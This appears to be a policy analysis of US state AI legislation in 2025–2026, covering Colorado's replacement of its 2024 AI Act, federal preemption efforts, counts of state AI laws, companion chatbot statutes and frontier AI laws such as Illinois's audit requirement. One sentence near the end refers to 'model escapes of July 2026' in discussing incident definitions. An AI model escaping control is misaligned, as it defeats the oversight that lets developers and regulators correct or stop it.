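In October 2025 Polis set up a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. The group released a draft in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser that paused enforcement, as described in McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*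 (2026). The court did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

The working group finished its draft weeks before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't explain much of the replacement's content. Broader federal pressure is a more plausible influence, because President Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), Skadden interpreted the change as a sign that opposition from industry and the Trump administration may be influencing some states.

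SB 26-189 was not the bill Rodriguez had hoped for, according to The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026), but he sponsored it. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez said. The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

### The same applicant under the new law

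The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the term "high-risk AI systems" with "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output about a person. It covers the retailer's tool and any other such software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the result.

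The new law drops most of the preventive requirements. Neither company has a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination or has to report discrimination to the attorney general. The retailer does not need a risk management policy, impact assessment or annual review. The vendor must still give the retailer instructions and describe the tool's intended uses, known risks and limitations, and the kinds of data it was trained on. But the law does not require anyone to check whether the tool penalizes mothers before it is first used to reject someone.

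The retailer must still tell applicants about the tool, but a prominent notice beside the online application form is enough. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and to tell them how to request details such as the tool's name and data sources.

The rejected applicant can ask to correct factual errors, but not scores or predictions, so she has nothing to correct if the tool recorded her employment gap accurately. She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to overturn the decision, and consider the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the tool's output. The retailer owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company that rejects thousands of applicants a month will probably argue that reviewing them all does not meet that standard.

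Individuals cannot sue under the act itself. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem that can be fixed, but companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose that grace period.

She can, however, bring a claim under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, and the new act gives her some help. Under the act, both developers and deployers may be liable in such cases, each according to its share of the fault. The vendor is liable only if the retailer used the tool as the vendor intended, so if the vendor's contract and instructions ruled out automatic rejections, the retailer alone would probably be liable for them. Developers no longer have to prevent discrimination in advance, but the act voids contract terms that would shift one company's liability for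 its own discrimination onto the other. This is a partial answer to the dispute that defeated the AI Sunshine Act.

### Federal objections and the unfinished rules

Federal criticism continued after Colorado adopted the narrower law. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC cited the 2024 law as an example of states making companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed that law.

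The FTC said that Colorado's replacement law "poses many of the same concerns" because its liability provisions pressure developers to alter their models' output. In the FTC's view, this could make the output less accurate and so deceive consumers, violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. On that basis, federal law might preempt Colorado's.

This argument seems weak when applied to SB 26-189. The liability in question comes from Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law, which the act applies to automated decisions. If pressure from such liability were enough for preemption, state discrimination law would be at risk wherever a company uses software to make decisions. In any case, a proposed policy statement doesn't strike down a state law. In late November, the new act was still due to take effect on January 1 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

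Much will depend on the rules that Attorney General Weiser has to adopt by the same date. His office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. EPIC and two other consumer groups worried instead that the rules would be too lenient. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

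### How Oduro's forecast held up

In July 2026, Tech Policy Press published *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy. He called Colorado's replacement law the most notable case in a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection". He was right about the preventive duties but less precise in saying that Colorado had scaled back the law's scope. The new definition covers more technology, including conventional scoring tools that might not have counted as AI before.

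Oduro's main prediction came true. The industry got another session, and by its end the legislature had replaced the law with a weaker one. She also expected industry opposition to make any meaningful compromise difficult, and on this the record is mixed. A group that included consumer advocates reached an agreement, and the legislature passed it by margins about as wide as those of 2024. She could reply that a deal without a duty of care is not a meaningful compromise, and Rodriguez himself said the consumer protections were "not as much as I would have liked".

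The outcome supports her forecast more strongly than her explanation. Industry wanted the law narrowed, but so did the governor, who had doubted it since he signed it, and federal pressure grew considerably after she wrote.

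## Counting state AI laws under federal pressure

In the spring of 2025, Congress came close to blocking enforcement of many state AI laws. On May 13, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of the year's budget bill, and the full House passed the bill later that month. The moratorium would have covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have enforced criminal penalties, general laws that also applied to AI, and laws meant to speed up its adoption.

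The Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on June 5, made accepting the moratorium a condition of receiving funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), according to the committee's senior Democrat, Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) explains that supporters of a moratorium wanted consistent national rules and time for Congress to write them.

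### Which laws the moratorium might have blocked

Nobody was sure which laws the moratorium would reach. *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025), published on June 6, covered one attempt to identify them, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had shared with Tech Policy Press in advance. Lima-Strong noted that the group opposed the moratorium and that its funders included Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, but did not mention that Omidyar also funds Tech Policy Press.

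The group's paper, Haykel (2025), *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, compared 16 state laws from five policy areas with the moratorium's wording. It rated six as likely to be void, eight as possibly void and two as unlikely to be void.

The six likely cases all set requirements directly for AI. They included Colorado's 2024 act, two Illinois laws on AI in hiring, and California's training-data law, AB 2013. The two unlikely cases, from California and New Hampshire, governed only how state agencies use AI, which is not interstate commerce, according to the paper.

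Most of the eight in between, such as New York's limits on addictive social media feeds for children, reached AI indirectly. The moratorium defined an automated decision system as any process that is derived from statistics, data analytics or AI and produces a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences a human decision. A feed that ranks posts might fit that definition, though the drafters probably did not have social media in mind.

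Haykel did not apply the test consistently. The paper rated Tennessee's law against AI voice and likeness copies "possible", partly because the law amended an older intellectual property statute, and a court might treat the whole statute as a general law. One of the Illinois hiring laws also amended an older general statute, the state's Human Rights Act, but the paper rated it "likely" without that caveat. The group also picked the 16 laws as case studies, so six out of 16 is not an estimate of the share of state AI laws at risk.

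The paper accepted that preemption could spare small companies the cost of complying with many different rules. Its main objection was that Congress was offering nothing to replace the laws it would block.

### The executive order

The Senate rejected the moratorium that summer. By November, Republicans were circulating new preemption language, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order and said at the ceremony that AI developers needed "a central source of approval", according to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*.

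An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for part of their BEAD money.
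- Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission would issue the policy statement that later criticized Colorado.

The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and government use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the bill, so the order did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

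Several of these tasks were due by March 11, 2026, but only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The task force was in place by January 9, but state legislators spent at least the first part of their sessions without an official list of the laws that could cost their states money.

### Babwah Brennen's count

In his July 2026 survey for Tech Policy Press, Babwah Brennen used counts from his center at New York University. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted any fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. He separately counted 28 data center laws, one more than a year earlier.

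The subjects of the laws changed more than their number. State legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14. In 2025, only California and New York, both run by Democrats, had passed such laws. In 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed chatbot or similar laws. The parties still disagreed over details, and Republican bills were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

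Republicans and Democrats were passing similar laws in different states, which Babwah Brennen called cross-partisan alignment. This is different from bipartisan lawmaking, which hardly changed. The share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties went from 32 percent to 31 percent.

The content of data center laws also changed. For about 15 years, states had mostly offered the industry tax breaks. In 2026, Oklahoma required electric companies to create rates that make large users pay their own costs, Idaho restricted where data centers could buy cooling water, and Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new data centers, but the governor vetoed it.

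Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination declined, with Colorado's retreat as the main example, while narrower consumer protections grew. At least six new laws restricted how health insurers use AI, and Connecticut and Nebraska passed limits on AI-driven pricing.

### Did federal pressure cause the change?

Babwah Brennen wrote only that federal efforts "may have" limited the number of states passing AI laws and influenced what they passed. That caution was justified because ten of the 21 states without a new AI law, including California, were still in session.

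Even if all ten of those states had passed a law, the year would have ended at 39 states, against 46 in 2025. The calendar explains some of the remaining gap, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years and had little opportunity to pass anything in 2026. That leaves seven states that had met, finished and passed no AI law, compared with four that passed none in 2025. A difference of three states is weak evidence that federal pressure deterred legislatures, although some of the ten may also have finished without passing a law.

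The order applied to every state at once, so there is no comparison group. A fall from 121 laws to 109 could be a reaction to the order or ordinary variation after a busy year.

The change in subjects is better evidence, but it is mixed. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) argued that preemption efforts had chilled other AI bills while the child safety exemption "paved the way" for chatbot laws. The timing fits, and legislators may well have taken the exemption as a sign of safety even though it covered only the proposed bill. But they had also been hearing testimony about chatbot users who were harmed, and Babwah Brennen himself thought chatbots and data centers would have attracted attention anyway. The theory also does not easily explain the growth in consumer protection bills, which were not on the order's list of exemptions.

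Governors are another plausible cause. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that state lawmakers had retreated from broad bills after governors vetoed or derailed them as too hard on the industry. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 more than a year before the order.

### The broadband comparison

Babwah Brennen also tested more directly whether the threat to BEAD funds had worked. If it had, states with more money at stake should have been less willing to pass AI laws. The 29 states with new laws had an average allocation of $742.2 million, compared with $920.9 million for the 21 without, which is consistent with the threat having worked.

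He then asked what would happen once California passed a law, as everyone expected and as it later did. NTIA's *State Allocation Totals*, from the federal agency that runs BEAD, gives California $1,864,136,508.93. Moving that amount across produces these averages:

- **States with AI laws:** (29 × $742.2 million + $1,864.1 million) ÷ 30 = $779.6 million
- **States without:** (21 × $920.9 million − $1,864.1 million) ÷ 20 = $873.7 million

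The article swaps these two results. California's move shrinks the gap from about $179 million to $94 million, but the pattern holds. It seems to reverse only because, as printed, the states with AI laws have more broadband money.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from Texas. Its $3.31 billion allocation is by far the largest, and it almost certainly belongs to the group without new laws because its legislature had no regular session. Without California and Texas, the average allocation is $742 million for states with new laws and about $745 million for states without them. Babwah Brennen was therefore right that the figures show no simple BEAD effect, and these averages support him more strongly than the printed numbers do.

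Total allocations also overstate what states could lose, because the order threatened only "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid for building its networks. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026) puts California's building costs at $1.415 billion, which leaves about $449 million, or 24 percent of the allocation. A proper test would compare states' non-deployment funds and leave out states whose legislatures never met.

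### Why the totals differ

Babwah Brennen's center counted 159 AI laws in 2025. His article does not explain what qualifies as an AI law, but his examples show a broad definition that includes rules for a single industry, such as health insurance, and for a single use, such as setting prices.

IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, counts far fewer. Its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), last updated in October 2025, lists seven laws in four states: three in California, two in Utah, and one each in Colorado and Texas. It includes only laws that apply to private organizations across many sectors, so it leaves out Illinois's hiring laws, which Americans for Responsible Innovation had put among the most likely to fall. A narrow list is easier to keep accurate, but this one still gave Colorado's act its original start date of February 2026 more than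 a month after the legislature had delayed it.

Both counts are defensible, but quoting either as "the number of state AI laws" is misleading. A company that wants to know which general AI rules it faces can start with the seven laws, while a researcher studying how active legislatures are needs the larger number.

Even broad counts of state AI laws differ. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that the tracking firm MultiState found 145 AI laws enacted in 2025, which differs from the New York University figure by 14. That gap is larger than the drop of 12 in the 2026 survey, though the drop could still be real if the center applied the same rules in both years.

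*Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, counts 657 bills mainly about AI in 2025. The center's software searches bills for about 128 patterns and separately groups bills on other subjects that mention AI. Dividing 159 laws by 657 bills gives about a quarter, which is of little use as a passage rate because the two centers define an AI bill differently.

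A keyword search alone can also catch bills that have little to do with AI. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025) describes a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University that screened out such bills, including an Arizona measure on pornography that mentioned facial recognition once. About 30 percent of the remaining bills focused on setting up task forces, which put no duties on any company.

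### What 12 chatbot laws require

Counts differ even for companion chatbot laws alone. Babwah Brennen counted 14 new laws by July 2026, while MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that 12 states had enacted them that year. Some of the difference may come from mental health chatbots, which several states regulate separately. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) also identified eleven ways that bills define the chatbots they cover.

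Tech Policy Press published a more useful comparison on September 1, again by the DLA Piper lawyers who reviewed California's bills. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, included the 2025 laws of California and New York and compared what each statute requires. All 12 make companies disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and all 12 require a procedure for detecting suicidal statements and directing the user to help. Beyond that they diverge:

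- **Children:** ten of the laws add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content. New York's and Rhode Island's do not.
- **Age:** under most of the laws, these protections start once the company knows, or has grounds to know, that it is dealing with a child. In Colorado and Georgia companies must also make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate age, though Georgia asks for this only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content.
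- **Crises:** Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also requires companies to draw on clinical expertise.
- **Products:** five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others require humanlike features and an ongoing relationship with the user.

Connecticut's law is the outlier because it forbids companies to offer minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company in Georgia can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures, but in Connecticut it may have to keep minors off the product altogether, which is close to what Newsom rejected when he vetoed AB 1064. A count of state laws treats Connecticut's law and Rhode Island's as equal.

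The statutes also leave some questions open. Colorado requires "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence, and its attorney general proposed rules in August for judging them. The proposed factors include how well a company tests its safeguards, monitors them and fixes problems. Tobey and colleagues expected other states to look to the final rules because no other state had comparable guidance. The article is mostly about compliance and gives no evidence on whether any of these measures protects children.

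### Frontier laws and Congress

Regulation of frontier AI stayed in Democratic states. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Connecticut enacted only whistleblower protections in 2026. Babwah Brennen described Illinois as about to go further, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's bill on July 6, the day the survey appeared.

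Illinois became the third state with a full frontier AI law and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and must have access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, and the company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

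This is a real but limited addition to SB 53. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that an auditor checks whether a company follows the framework it wrote for itself. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. The Senate text also counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The model escapes of July 2026 would not have qualified as a loss of control under that definition.

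The first disclosure duties start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard. That weakens the complaint about 50 conflicting regimes, at least for frontier models. To avoid a patchwork within the state, the Illinois law also bars cities and counties from regulating AI.

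Congress had still not passed a national framework by early December 2026. Transformer described three major proposals on frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits where they went further than the federal rules.
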